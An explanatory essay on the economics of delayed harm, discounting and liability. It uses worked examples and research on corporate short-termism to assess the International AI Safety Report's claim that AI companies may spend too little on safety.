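# Why delayed harms lead to too little spending on prevention, and what this means for advanced AI

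## What is the claim about delayed harm and prevention?

A firm that can pay today to prevent a harm thirty years away may spend less on prevention than society would want. Economists and lawyers have made versions of this claim about pollution, product safety and corporate finance. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gave it as one reason why AI companies may spend too little on safety.

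Suppose a factory stores liquid waste in an unlined pond. A lining would cost $10 million today. Without one, the waste will reach the neighbouring town's drinking water in thirty years and do $100 million of damage, in today's prices. The lining is *prevention*, or risk mitigation, which means spending now that lowers the probability or size of a later harm. The damage is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker, because the factory's owners don't drink the town's water. The thirty years between the act and the harm are the harm's *latency*.

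To compare $10 million now with $100 million later, economists convert the later sum into its *present value*, meaning what it is worth today. Money in hand can earn a return, so a dollar due in thirty years is worth less than a dollar now. The *discount rate*, r, is the yearly rate at which they mark future sums down. For a harm H that arrives after T years,

present value = H / (1 + r)ᵀ

At a rate of 5 percent, the damage to the town has a present value of $100 million / 1.05³⁰, or about $23.1 million. The lining costs $10 million and saves $23.1 million, so society gains if the factory installs it.

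Now move the same damage sixty years away. Its present value falls to about $5.4 million, and the lining costs more than it saves, even if the factory's owners care about the town as much as about themselves. They would spend nothing, and on this reckoning they would be right. *Underinvestment* therefore cannot simply mean spending less on distant harms than on near ones. It means prevention below the level at which one more dollar would save society exactly one dollar of expected harm in present value, where "expected" means that the harm is multiplied by its probability. *Corporate Short-Termism and Intertemporal Choice*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, makes a parallel point about corporate strategy: a short-term plan, if it is profitable enough, beats a long-term one, so a preference for early results is not inefficient in itself. (Which rate society ought to use is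 a separate dispute, and a large one, because over thirty years or more a small change in r moves the answer a long way.)

### From the act to the payment

The calculation so far assumes the factory would pay the $100 million. Conscience aside, the owners have a reason to count the damage only if they would have to pay for some of it, and several things must happen before they do.

1. **Act.** The factory fills the pond without a lining.
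2. **Harm.** The waste reaches the water and people fall ill.
3. **Discovery.** Someone notices that the town has more illness than it should. This can take years if the illness is a common one or if nobody tests the water.
4. **Attribution.** Someone shows that the waste caused the illness, rather than smoking or a different chemical, and that it came from this pond.
5. **Payment.** A court or a regulator makes the firm pay, perhaps after appeals.

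The time from the first step to the last is the *payment lag*. It includes the latency but can be much longer. Suppose that discovery takes five years, attribution four and litigation three. The harm still appears in year 30, but the bill arrives in year 42, and at 5 percent a bill of $100 million in year 42 has a present value of only $12.9 million. Society's loss is still $23.1 million, because the townspeople fell ill in year 30 whatever the courts did afterwards. The two figures differ by $10.2 million although the owners and society use the same discount rate. (A court that added twelve years of interest at 5 percent to the award would close the gap.)

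In this example, the lining is still barely worth buying for the owners. It stops being worth buying once they account for the chance that any of the last three steps fails altogether.

### The claim in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The report is meant to give governments a common account of the science, so a claim in it can matter more than the same claim in a journal. It does not recommend policies.

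Bengio wrote that when there is a significant time lag between actions and their consequences, economic theory suggests that "market actors may systematically underinvest in risk mitigation". He added that uncertainty about the harms compounds the problem because it makes the right amount of prevention hard to work out. He acknowledged that empirical evidence on the question is scarce and relied on the theoretical argument that firms have an incentive to spend too little because the costs of mitigation are immediate, while its benefits are uncertain and lie in the future.

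The passage is part of one paragraph in a chapter on the societal obstacles to managing AI risk. The chapter's main headings are the speed of AI development, competition between developers, the growing power of a few companies, and unclear legal liability. The time lag is listed among "several other factors" at the end of the discussion of powerful companies. It appears to have been a late addition, because it is absent from the parallel passages on competition, regulation and liability in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which preceded the full edition.

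Bengio treated externalities separately, in the sentence before. For these he cited a standard book on environmental policy by William Baumol and Wallace Oates, a review of the economics of tobacco regulation, and a paper on regulating AI. He cited only a law article by Lynne Dallas, dated 2012 in the AI report, for the time lag, and nothing for the effect of uncertainty.

Dallas (2011), in *Short-Termism, the Financial Crisis, and Corporate Governance*, asked why managers and investors focus on quarterly earnings and short-term portfolio returns at the expense of a firm's long-term value, with particular attention to the financial crisis of 2007–2009. This problem is close to the claim about delayed harm but differs in who bears the loss and when. If a bank's managers chase this quarter's earnings, its owners may bear much of the loss themselves within a few years, whereas the townspeople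 in the pond example own no shares in the factory and the harm takes thirty years to reach them. The article therefore gives some reason to think that firms neglect the future, but only weak support for the view that they systematically neglect harms to strangers decades away.

The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), states the claim more briefly and places it more prominently, at the start of a passage on market failures, which are now one of four main categories of challenge. The claim is that private actors have fewer incentives to invest in safety where harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". The passage cites Baumol and Oates, the tobacco review, and Dallas for this. All three were already in the 2025 edition, so the added prominence does not reflect new evidence. The two works previously cited for the point about externalities are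 now also cited for a sentence about delay, and the passage no longer includes the earlier remark that evidence is scarce.

The new wording does have an advantage, because its adjectives identify different obstacles between a harmful act and payment for it. A delayed harm appears long after the act. When a harm is hard to trace, victims may be unable to show who caused it. A diffuse harm spreads small losses over many people, so few have reason to investigate or sue. Any of these can occur without the others. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that enable people to create intimate images of others without their consent, where the victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer does not. This example illustrates an externality well but delay poorly, because the harm can occur within hours.

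Attribution may be the most important step for AI, even when the harm appears quickly. In the 2025 edition, Bengio noted that evidence of negligence is hard to gather because developers struggle to interpret how their models reach a decision and companies often keep their training data and procedures confidential. Bengio and colleagues added that responsibility is spread across the companies that develop a model, build applications on it, or deploy it, as well as the users. A victim might know on the first day that an AI system had caused a loss and still need years to establish whose decision was at fault.

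Others have since linked the timing claim to competition. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal analysis of whether insurers could help to regulate advanced AI, attributes "temporal mismatches" between short-term competitive pressure and long-term safety to the fight for market dominance. On this account, AI companies plan only a short way ahead because a rival may overtake them in the meantime. However, Bengio pointed out in his own discussion of competition that releasing a risky model can damage users' trust and a company's reputation, which gives a developer that plans for the long term a business reason to spend more on safety than immediate pressures suggest.

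### Discounting, escape and uncertainty

Suppose the factory's managers refuse to buy the lining. The claim about delayed harm, as both editions state it, is compatible with several quite different explanations for their refusal.

One is that the managers discount the future more heavily than society does. Many firms set a *hurdle rate*, the minimum yearly return they demand before they approve an investment. If this factory's hurdle rate is 10 percent, then a bill of $100 million in thirty years has a present value of $5.7 million, and a $10 million lining looks like a waste of money. The managers may expect to pay for all of the damage when it appears, but give that future payment little weight. The behaviour that Dallas described would be an example of this.

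The managers may instead use society's rate of 5 percent but doubt that they will ever have to pay. Over forty-two years witnesses die, records disappear and companies close. If the managers put the chance of paying at one half, the $12.9 million bill becomes an expected $6.4 million, and they again decline. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this kind of escape from liability central to its account of AI deployment. Firms that deploy AI agents do not bear the full social cost of the risks they leave unchecked, and how much they spend on checking depends on how far liability cuts into their profits, which the paper calls the "priced liability wedge".

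Delay can shrink that wedge, and spending on prevention with it, but an externality can cause underinvestment without any delay. If the waste reached the town tomorrow and nobody could make the factory pay, its owners would still have no financial reason to line the pond. Roe (2022), in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, argued that critics of the stock market regularly confuse the two problems. He pointed out that a company can leak toxins into an aquifer year after year as a deliberate long-term strategy, and nobody would praise it for planning ahead. In his view, pollution, climate damage and the financial risk-taking that damaged the economy in 2008–2009 come mainly from firms' ability to put costs on other people.

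The AI report's only citation for the effect of a time lag is an article that treats the financial crisis as a leading case of short-termism, but Roe attributes that crisis mainly to externalities. Both could be partly right, since a bank can be short-sighted and also expect others to share its losses. But if Roe is right about the main cause, the crisis is weak evidence that delay by itself reduces prevention.

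Uncertainty about whether harm will occur does not by itself lead to less prevention. Suppose the managers would pay in full as soon as the harm appeared, but do not know whether the waste will ever reach the water. If they put the chance at 50 percent, the expected harm has a present value of $11.6 million, so the $10 million lining is still worth buying. The same is true if they think the chance is equally likely to be 20 percent or 80 percent, since the average is 50 percent. Uncertainty does lead to less prevention if the managers put off the decision until they know more, or if they leave whatever they cannot quantify out of their accounts. It might well lead them to spend more if they feared that a large award could bankrupt the firm.

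It matters which explanation is correct because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Roe objects that taxes on share trading and rewards for long-term shareholding, both popular cures for short-termism, do not change a polluter's incentives, because even a manager who looks further ahead does not expect the firm to pay for the harm. The explanations also predict different behaviour, which researchers can look for. Managers who discount heavily should neglect all of the firm's distant returns, including those from research and new plant that would profit its own shareholders in twenty years. If managers invest freely in a plant that will take twenty years to pay off and refuse only the lining, a high discount rate is probably not the reason.

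## When does delay make a firm spend too little on prevention?

In the pond example, the factory either bought the lining or did not. Firms usually have to choose how much prevention to buy, since they can always hire another inspector or test for another month. Economists who study accident law have a standard model for choosing the amount. If we add the date of the harm to this model, we can separate the fall in spending that delay justifies from the fall that it does not.

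### The model of care

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) models a firm that cares only about its expected costs and whose possible victims are strangers. The firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes the total of spending and expected harm, x + p(x)h. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm whether or not they were careless, so the firm bears this same total and chooses the same x. Shavell credits this result to Brown (1973). It also holds if care takes several forms, or reduces the size of the harm as well as its probability.

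The harm in this basic version has no date. To add one, let V be the present value of what the firm will pay if the harm occurs. The firm then minimises

x + p(x)V

One more dollar of prevention lowers the probability of harm by −p′(x), where p′(x) is the slope of p(x) and is negative. The dollar therefore saves the firm −p′(x)V. If that is more than a dollar, the firm gains by spending more, and if it is less, the firm has already spent too much. The best x is the one at which the last dollar saves exactly a dollar:

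−p′(x)V = 1

The level of prevention that is best for society satisfies the same equation, with V as the present value of the harm rather than of the firm's bill.

### A billion-dollar harm in thirty years

Suppose that a chemical plant may cause $1 billion of harm in 30 years, and that the firm is certain to pay for all of it if it happens. With x in millions of dollars, let the probability of harm be

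p(x) = 0.5e^(−x/10)

If the firm spends nothing, the harm has a 50 percent chance of happening. Spending $10 million cuts that chance to about 18 percent, and spending another $10 million cuts it to about 7 percent.

At a discount rate of 3 percent, V is $1,000 million / 1.03³⁰, or $412 million. The slope of p(x) is −0.05e^(−x/10), so the condition for the best x becomes

0.05e^(−x/10) × 412 = 1

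Rearranging gives e^(x/10) = 20.6, so x = 10 × ln(20.6), or $30.3 million. At that level of spending, the probability of harm is 2.4 percent and the firm's expected bill is $10 million, so the risk costs the firm $40.3 million in all.

The same calculation with higher discount rates gives much lower spending. The table's last column adds the firm's spending to the expected harm, with the harm discounted at 3 percent in every row.

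| Firm's discount rate | Present value of the bill (V) | Firm's best spending (x) | Remaining probability of harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $412 million | $30.3 million | 2.4% | $40.3 million |
| 7% | $131 million | $18.8 million | 7.6% | $50.2 million |
| 12% | $33 million | $5.1 million | 30% | $128.6 million |

As a firm's discount rate rises, the loss to society grows much faster than the firm's saving on prevention. Compared with a firm that discounts at 3 percent, one that discounts at 7 percent spends $11.5 million less on prevention and leaves society about $10 million worse off overall. A firm that discounts at 12 percent spends $25 million less and leaves society $88 million worse off overall. This is because the later dollars a firm cuts would have prevented much more harm than the first ones.

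Spending falls to zero while V is still well above zero. The first dollars of prevention lower the probability of harm by 5 percentage points per million spent, so each million saves 0.05V. Once V drops below $20 million, even these dollars save less than they cost, and every later dollar saves less still. For a $1 billion harm, V falls to that threshold after about 132 years at a discount rate of 3 percent, 58 years at 7 percent and 35 years at 12 percent. The threshold exists only because the first dollar has a limited effect, so a firm would still take a nearly free precaution, such as a warning label.

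### Why discounting alone is not a market failure

If the $1 billion harm happened immediately, the best spending on prevention would be $39.1 million. If it happens thirty years from now, a discount rate of 3 percent lowers the best spending to $30.3 million. This lower spending is efficient if society's rate is also 3 percent and the firm will pay for the harm in full, as it was for the pond lining when the harm was sixty years away. Delay leads to a *market failure*, in which private decisions leave society worse off than it could be, only when the firm's V differs from society's.

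When a firm discounts the future at a higher rate than society does, it spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with delay. In the example, a firm that discounts at 7 percent spends the right amount to prevent an immediate harm. Each extra year of delay lowers society's best spending by about $0.30 million and the firm's spending by $0.68 million, so the shortfall grows by about $0.38 million per year of delay until the firm spends nothing.

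When a firm might escape payment, delay adds to underinvestment only if it makes escape more likely. In the chemical plant example, a firm with an even chance of escaping the bill would cut its spending by $6.9 million, whether the harm came tomorrow or in thirty years. The passage on time lags in the *International AI Safety Report* therefore leaves out a step, since a lag causes underinvestment only if one of these gaps is present.

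The gap also affects how many risky plants firms build. To a firm that discounts at 12 percent, the risk from each plant seems to cost $15.1 million ($5.1 million for prevention plus an expected bill of $10 million). The cost to society is $128.6 million. If a plant would earn $50 million before these costs, the firm will build it, although society would be better off without it. Shavell showed that strict liability leads firms to choose the right amounts of both care and activity, but he assumed that firms pay for harm at the value society places on it.

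Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Otherwise they apply the *negligence* rule, under which an injurer pays only if its care fell below a standard that the court sets. Suppose the court requires $30.3 million of prevention. A firm that spends this much owes nothing later. If it instead chose its own level of prevention, its total cost would be $31.6 million at a discount rate of 6 percent, so it complies. At 7 percent, that total would be only $28.8 million, so it ignores the standard. A negligence rule can therefore correct a modest gap in discount rates but not a large one.

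Under strict liability, as Shavell noted, the court needs only to observe the harm, but under negligence it must also know how much care the firm took and how much it should have taken. If the harm takes thirty years to appear, the court must reconstruct what the firm could reasonably have done three decades earlier. Firms may also neglect any precaution that the court cannot observe.

### What should the social discount rate be?

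The verdict on the chemical firm depends on the 3 percent assigned to society. The usual starting point for choosing such a figure is the *Ramsey rule*, named after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is the rate of *pure time preference*, at which society discounts future wellbeing merely because it is in the future. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they grow richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The product μg therefore reflects the expectation that people in thirty years will be richer than people today, so losing a given sum will hurt them less. All these rates are real, meaning net of inflation.

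British official practice shows how much judgement goes into the figures. Until 2026 the Treasury put δ at 0.5 percent, μ at 1 and g at 2 percent, then added 1 percent for catastrophic risk, which made 3.5 percent. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, found the growth figure out of date because it was the average for 1949 to 1999. They proposed growth of 1.5 percent and a μ of 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5 percent for the possibility of rare economic disasters, on the ground that the prospect of a severe slump makes safe savings more valuable. The sum is

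0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

They rounded this up to 2 percent after comparing it with other evidence, including inflation-linked British government bonds, which were paying about 2.2 percent over thirty years. This rate is for risk-free benefits. They added 1 percentage point for the risk in an average public project, a compromise between the 0.5 they could justify with their welfare model and the 1.9 they inferred from financial markets. The government has since cut its headline rate from 3.5 to 3 percent (University of York, 2026) and will review it every five years.

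A lower discount rate may be appropriate for some harms. Prevention whose benefits come when society is in deep trouble is worth more than its average return suggests, because people value an extra pound most when they are poor. Freeman and Groom recommended a rate of 1.5 percent for public programmes against severe risks to society as a whole, such as preparations for a pandemic. A local chemical leak would not qualify, but at that rate the best spending in the chemical example would rise from $30.3 million to $34.7 million.

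The best-known dispute over the social rate concerns climate change. In *The Economics of Climate Change* (2006), a review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, to allow only for the chance of human extinction. With μ at 1 and growth of about 1.3 percent, his rate was about 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus replied in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) that a discount rate should be consistent with the returns people actually earn and demand on investments. His model used a δ of 1.5 percent and a μ of 2, which with growth of about 2 percent gives a rate of roughly 5.5 percent.

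When the harm is thirty years away, the choice between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates moderately changes how much a firm should spend on prevention. In the chemical example, the best spending is $35 million at Stern's rate and $23.1 million at Nordhaus's. If the harm is a century away, the best spending is $25.2 million at Stern's rate and zero at Nordhaus's.

The dispute is partly ethical. Stern thought it wrong for a government to give people's wellbeing less weight because they live later, while Nordhaus thought a government should not replace the preferences people show in markets with a philosopher's. The two also differed partly because the return on capital that Nordhaus matched includes a reward for bearing risk. Freeman and Groom concluded that the gap between welfare-based and market-based rates is often overstated. When they compared risk-free rates, both methods gave about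 2 percent in Britain, although bond yields change and the two rates had been much further apart only a few years earlier.

Other specialists broadly accept that figure. Drupp, Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 experts on the risk-free social rate. The median recommendation was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters of the respondents found that rate acceptable. Most did not derive their answer from the simple Ramsey rule, so the agreement on the number hides disagreement about the reasons for it. (Two of the survey's four authors also wrote the British review, so the two works are not fully independent.)

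The United States has moved away from a 2 percent discount rate. In Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version gave rates of 3 percent for effects on consumption and 7 percent for effects on investment. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2 percent, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, an analysis by EDGI, a group that monitors US environmental agencies. OMB rescinded that version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

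In April 2025, OMB's director likewise revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94, a parallel document for federal spending programmes, and restored the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). OMB (2026) also publishes rates based on government borrowing costs, such as 4.1 percent over thirty years. That rate includes inflation and is meant for tasks such as comparing a lease with a purchase, so it is no guide to the value of preventing harm.

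The first two rows of the table use the two rates in the reinstated Circular A-4. A firm that spends $18.8 million on the chemical risk is spending $11.5 million too little if judged at 3 percent, and exactly the right amount if judged at 7 percent. At the abandoned rate of 2 percent, the best amount would be $33.2 million. Anyone who claims that firms discount future harm too heavily therefore has to say which social rate they are using. A firm that discounts at 12 percent spends too little by every official rate mentioned here, but it is much more debatable whether a firm that uses 6 or 7 percent does.

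### Should future lives count for less?

The calculations so far treat the harm as a sum of money, but many philosophers and some economists object to discounting deaths. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992) that the date of a death has no moral importance in itself. At a discount rate of 3 percent, one death today counts for as much as 2.4 deaths in thirty years or 19 in a century, which is hard to justify. The growth term in the Ramsey rule does not obviously justify it either. A richer person may miss a lost pound less, but there is no similar reason to think that they lose less by dying. In its earlier guidance, the Treasury accepted part of this argument and left the growth term out of its rate for health, which was only 1.5 percent.

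The main reply is based on *opportunity cost*, which is what the same money could have achieved elsewhere. Suppose $1 million spent on prevention today can save one life in thirty years. If invested instead, it might earn 3 percent a year and grow to $2.4 million by then, which could save more than two lives if the cost of saving a life had not risen. On this view, discounting compares two ways of helping future people and does not make them less important. Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin, in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (1983), added that discounting costs but not lives leads to an absurd result. If a programme can save the same number of lives at the same cost next year, waiting a year always makes it look better, because the discounted cost shrinks and the benefit does not. The same is true every year, so the programme never starts.

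This is a good argument against using different rates for money and lives without further adjustment, but it does not show that the present value of both should fall by 3 percent a year. Freeman and Groom recommended converting health into money in each future year, with its value rising as people become richer, and then discounting that money as usual. They suggested growth of about 2 percent a year as an acceptable default. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the present value of a given number of deaths then falls by only about 1 percent for each year of delay. If the $1 billion harm in the chemical example consisted of deaths valued at today's figures, it would be valued at $1.81 billion in year 30, and the best spending would rise from $30.3 million to $36.2 million. For projects that affect later generations, they also wanted officials to report the undiscounted figures for each year,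 so that ministers could discuss fairness separately.

Cowen and Parfit's objection keeps most of its force when nobody invests the money saved on prevention. The opportunity-cost reply assumes that this money grows and eventually helps the people at risk. But a firm that saves $10 million on prevention may pay it to shareholders, who can spend it the same year. Full liability makes the reply's assumption more realistic by requiring the firm to compensate victims or their families later, although no payment can compensate the dead.

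## Why might managers and investors discount future losses too heavily?

A chemical firm that discounts at 12 percent spends $5.1 million on a risk that warrants $30.3 million. Economists have offered several reasons why a firm might use such a high rate, or behave as if it did. Most of these reasons start from the fact that the people who set a firm's budget are usually not its only owners and rarely stay for thirty years.

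### Managers who leave before the harm appears

Suppose the manager of the chemical plant has a 15 percent chance of leaving each year and doesn't care what happens to the firm after she leaves. The chance that she will still be there in year 30 is 0.85³⁰, or about 0.8 percent. If she discounts money at 3 percent a year, the chance of leaving raises her effective discount rate to about 21 percent (1.03 / 0.85 − 1). She therefore treats the $1 billion bill in year 30 as a loss of $3.1 million today, well below the $20 million threshold under which the firm spends nothing on prevention.

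Few managers are that indifferent to future losses, and owning shares is supposed to make them care more. If investors knew that the plant lacked prevention, the share price would fall at once by the present value of the costs they expected, and a manager who owned shares would lose money long before the harm appeared. This incentive fails if investors cannot see that the manager has neglected prevention.

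There is good evidence that managers' decisions depend on when they can sell their shares. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017) that US companies slowed the growth of their research spending when more of the chief executive's shares were about to become saleable. Boards had set those dates years earlier, so a sudden shortage of good projects is unlikely to explain the pattern.

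*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 US finance executives and interviewed 20 more. If their company looked likely to miss its quarterly earnings target, 80 percent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. In answer to a separate question, 78 percent said they would give up some value for smoother earnings, though most of these would give up only a little. These are hypothetical choices by the minority of executives who replied, but it is still striking that so many would admit to a practice that costs their own shareholders money.

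Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017) that injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher at firms that only just met analysts' earnings forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Workplace injuries are immediate harms, so this is evidence that earnings pressure leads firms to cut prevention, but not that they cut more when harms are delayed.

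In her article on short-termism, Dallas argued that short-term pressure passes from clients to fund managers to executives. Clients judge fund managers on recent returns, so the funds trade in and out of shares and pay close attention to quarterly earnings. Executives who hold shares and expect annual bonuses then manage the business to boost those earnings. Before 2007, banks paid bonuses for making loans and selling securities whose losses appeared only later. Dallas wanted to change how firms pay executives and to encourage investors to hold shares for longer. Her article draws on other people's research and does not test her explanation.

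### Why managers inflate earnings that investors see through

Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) that managers will skip maintenance to improve this year's earnings even when investors know about the practice and allow for it.

In Stein's model, a manager can secretly raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for instance by postponing a repair. Investors see only the total reported earnings. They know high earnings tend to last, so they pay more for the shares when reported earnings are higher. The manager cares about both today's share price and the firm's long-run value.

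A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there is no interest, and moving b million dollars of earnings into this year lowers next year's earnings by b + b²/20 million, so the firm loses b²/20 million overall. Each extra dollar of reported earnings raises the firm's market value by $4, and the manager puts 20 percent weight on market value and 80 percent on the firm's true value. Moving one more dollar is then worth 0.2 × 4, or 80 cents, to him. It also loses the firm b/10 dollars, which he counts as 0.8 × b/10. The two are equal when b is 10, so he moves $10 million and the firm loses $5 million.

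Now let investors work this out.

1. The firm's earnings this year would honestly be $100 million. The manager reports $110 million.
2. Investors know his incentives, so they subtract $10 million and arrive at the true figure. The share price is correct.
3. Suppose he decides to be honest and reports $100 million. Investors cannot see that he has changed, so they still subtract $10 million and conclude that the firm earned only $90 million. Its market value falls by $40 million.
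4. He counts that fall as a loss of $8 million (20 percent of $40 million), and the $5 million that honesty saves the firm as a gain of $4 million (80 percent). He goes back to inflating.
5. Investors were therefore right to subtract $10 million and have no reason to stop.

This is an *equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. The inflation deceives no one but still wastes $5 million. Even the manager would be better off if he could prove he had stopped.

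This waste occurs only if investors cannot see each postponed repair, because otherwise postponing it would not raise the share price. Prevention is vulnerable to this problem because outsiders often cannot tell a neglected inspection from an efficient one. The manager in Stein's model also cares about the firm's long-run value, which restrains him, but less so if the loss comes after he has left or falls on someone else. Managers of a company with no profits can similarly inflate whatever figure investors extrapolate, such as revenue growth.

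### Prevention that is always due next year

The manager in Stein's model has consistent preferences. Someone with *present bias* does not. They give the present extra weight and so postpone costs that they had planned to bear. David Laibson popularised the standard model of this in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). A person weighs a stream of costs c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on as

c₀ + β(δc₁ + δ²c₂ + …)

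Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, applied once for each year of delay, and β is a further reduction applied to everything in the future. If β is 1, the person discounts in the usual way. If β is less than 1, the person discounts a delay from today to next year more heavily than a delay from next year to the year after.

Suppose a plant can install a safety upgrade for $100,000 in any year, and each year without it adds $20,000 of expected harm in the distant future. The owner's β is 0.7 and, to keep the sums simple, her δ is 1. If she installs the upgrade today, the cost feels like $100,000. If she plans to install it next year, the upgrade and the extra harm together feel like 0.7 × ($100,000 + $20,000), or $84,000. She therefore waits, sincerely intending to install it next year, but then she faces the same choice and waits again. After ten years she has added $200,000 of expected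 harm and still has not bought the upgrade. An owner with a β of 1 would have compared $100,000 with $120,000 and bought it in the first year.

The result depends on her not learning from experience, as Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin pointed out in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). An owner who knows she will keep putting it off compares acting today with the delay she expects. A two-year delay feels like $98,000, which is tolerable, but a three-year delay feels like $112,000, so she will wait two years at most.

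It is doubtful that present bias applies to organisations. Researchers have tested it mainly on individuals choosing between sums of money or unpleasant tasks. A company can borrow to spread a cost, and it has budgets, auditors and regulators' deadlines that make postponement harder. But Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that a group can be inconsistent over time even when every member is consistent. If members have different discount rates, the patient ones dominate plans for the distant future because the others hardly care about it. As the date approaches, the impatient ones care more and the group changes its mind, which could easily happen on a board.

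Company records could help distinguish present bias from a high discount rate. A firm with a steady 12 percent discount rate rejects the upgrade from the start, whereas a present-biased firm keeps approving it for next year. Optimism is harder to rule out, because a manager who thinks an accident is unlikely will also postpone the upgrade. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, lists overconfident founders among the distortions in the AI industry.

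### What discount rates do firms use?

In *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (1995), James Poterba and Lawrence Summers asked the chief executives of large US companies what minimum return, or hurdle rate, they required from an investment. The average was 12.2 percent after inflation, well above what shareholders had historically earned.

Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber have since built a much larger record for *Corporate Discount Rates* (2025), using the rates that managers mentioned in conference calls with investors. They compared each firm's hurdle rate with its *cost of capital*, the return that its lenders and shareholders require. Hurdle rates were typically in the mid-teens and the cost of capital was about 8 percent, both before adjusting for inflation. The gap widened over two decades because firms did not lower their hurdle rates as much as their cost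 of capital fell.

A rate in the mid-teens is roughly 12 or 13 percent after inflation, so the bottom row of the chemical firm's table is plausible. But a high hurdle rate is weak evidence of short-termism. Managers can supervise only so many projects, so they may set a high rate to reserve their time for the best ones. Head office may also demand 15 percent because it knows the people who propose projects exaggerate the returns. These studies also don't show that firms apply the same rate to prevention, since firms buy much of it because regulations require it.

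If a firm does use its hurdle rate for a future liability, it is making a mistake. A bill of $100 million in thirty years has a present value of $1.5 million at 15 percent and $55 million at 2 percent. The higher rate suits risky revenue because investors dislike income that tends to disappear in a recession, when they need it most, and so pay less for it. They have no such reason to shrink a bill. An expected payment that has nothing to do with the state of the economy should be discounted at close to the risk-free rate. If the bill is likely to arrive in a slump, the rate should be lower still, as Freeman and Groom argued for severe risks to society. (A higher rate can be right for a bill that would be largest in good times.)

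Raising the discount rate to allow for exaggerated forecasts also works backwards for future losses. Someone who wants a project approved will tend to overstate its revenue and understate its liabilities. A higher rate offsets the overstated revenue but makes the liabilities look even smaller. US accounting rules avoid most of this problem for one kind of liability, the future cost of dismantling a plant, which firms discount at a risk-free rate plus a margin for their own credit risk. Oddly, the margin means that a firm closer to bankruptcy reports a smaller liability for the same expected cost.

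### Long cancer trials

The best-known study of how delay affects private investment is *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams. It draws on cancer drug trials, which take longer when patients live longer because a drug usually has to be shown to prolong life to win approval. In the paper's prostate cancer example, a trial on patients whose disease had spread took three years and a trial on patients with localised disease took eighteen.

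"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?" found fewer clinical trials for the cancer types and stages where patients could expect to survive longer. Two comparisons make it less likely that this is because early cancers need new drugs less, or because scientists have fewer ideas for treating them. First, regulators accept evidence from blood tests in place of survival for blood cancers, which shortens the trials, and the number of those trials did not fall as survival rose. Second, the fall was steeper for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones. The paper estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

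Heavy discounting is only one possible cause of the shortfall. A patent lasts twenty years from filing, and companies usually file before the trials begin, so an eighteen-year trial leaves little time to sell the drug without competition. Even a perfectly patient company would avoid such a trial. Budish and his co-authors could not say how much each cause contributed.

The cancer study concerns delayed benefits, not delayed harms. The drug company gives up its own profits, whereas a firm that neglects prevention saves money now and may leave the loss to others. The study is therefore good evidence that delay changes what firms invest in, but much weaker evidence that firms neglect distant harms because they are impatient.

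### The case against short-termism

Steven Kaplan doubts that there is a general problem to explain. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he observed that critics have accused American companies of short-termism since around 1980. If they had been right, profits would have suffered by then, but profits were near record highs. Venture capitalists had also kept funding young companies that would take years to pay off, and investors paid high prices for them. Roe similarly points out that research spending rose over the decades when the stock market was supposedly holding it back.

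This is a strong reply to the claim that managers neglect their own shareholders' future. It is a much weaker reply to the claim that companies spend too little on prevention, because profits do not include harm to strangers. For example, a study of DuPont's pollution found that the company's choice to pollute looked rational rather than myopic.

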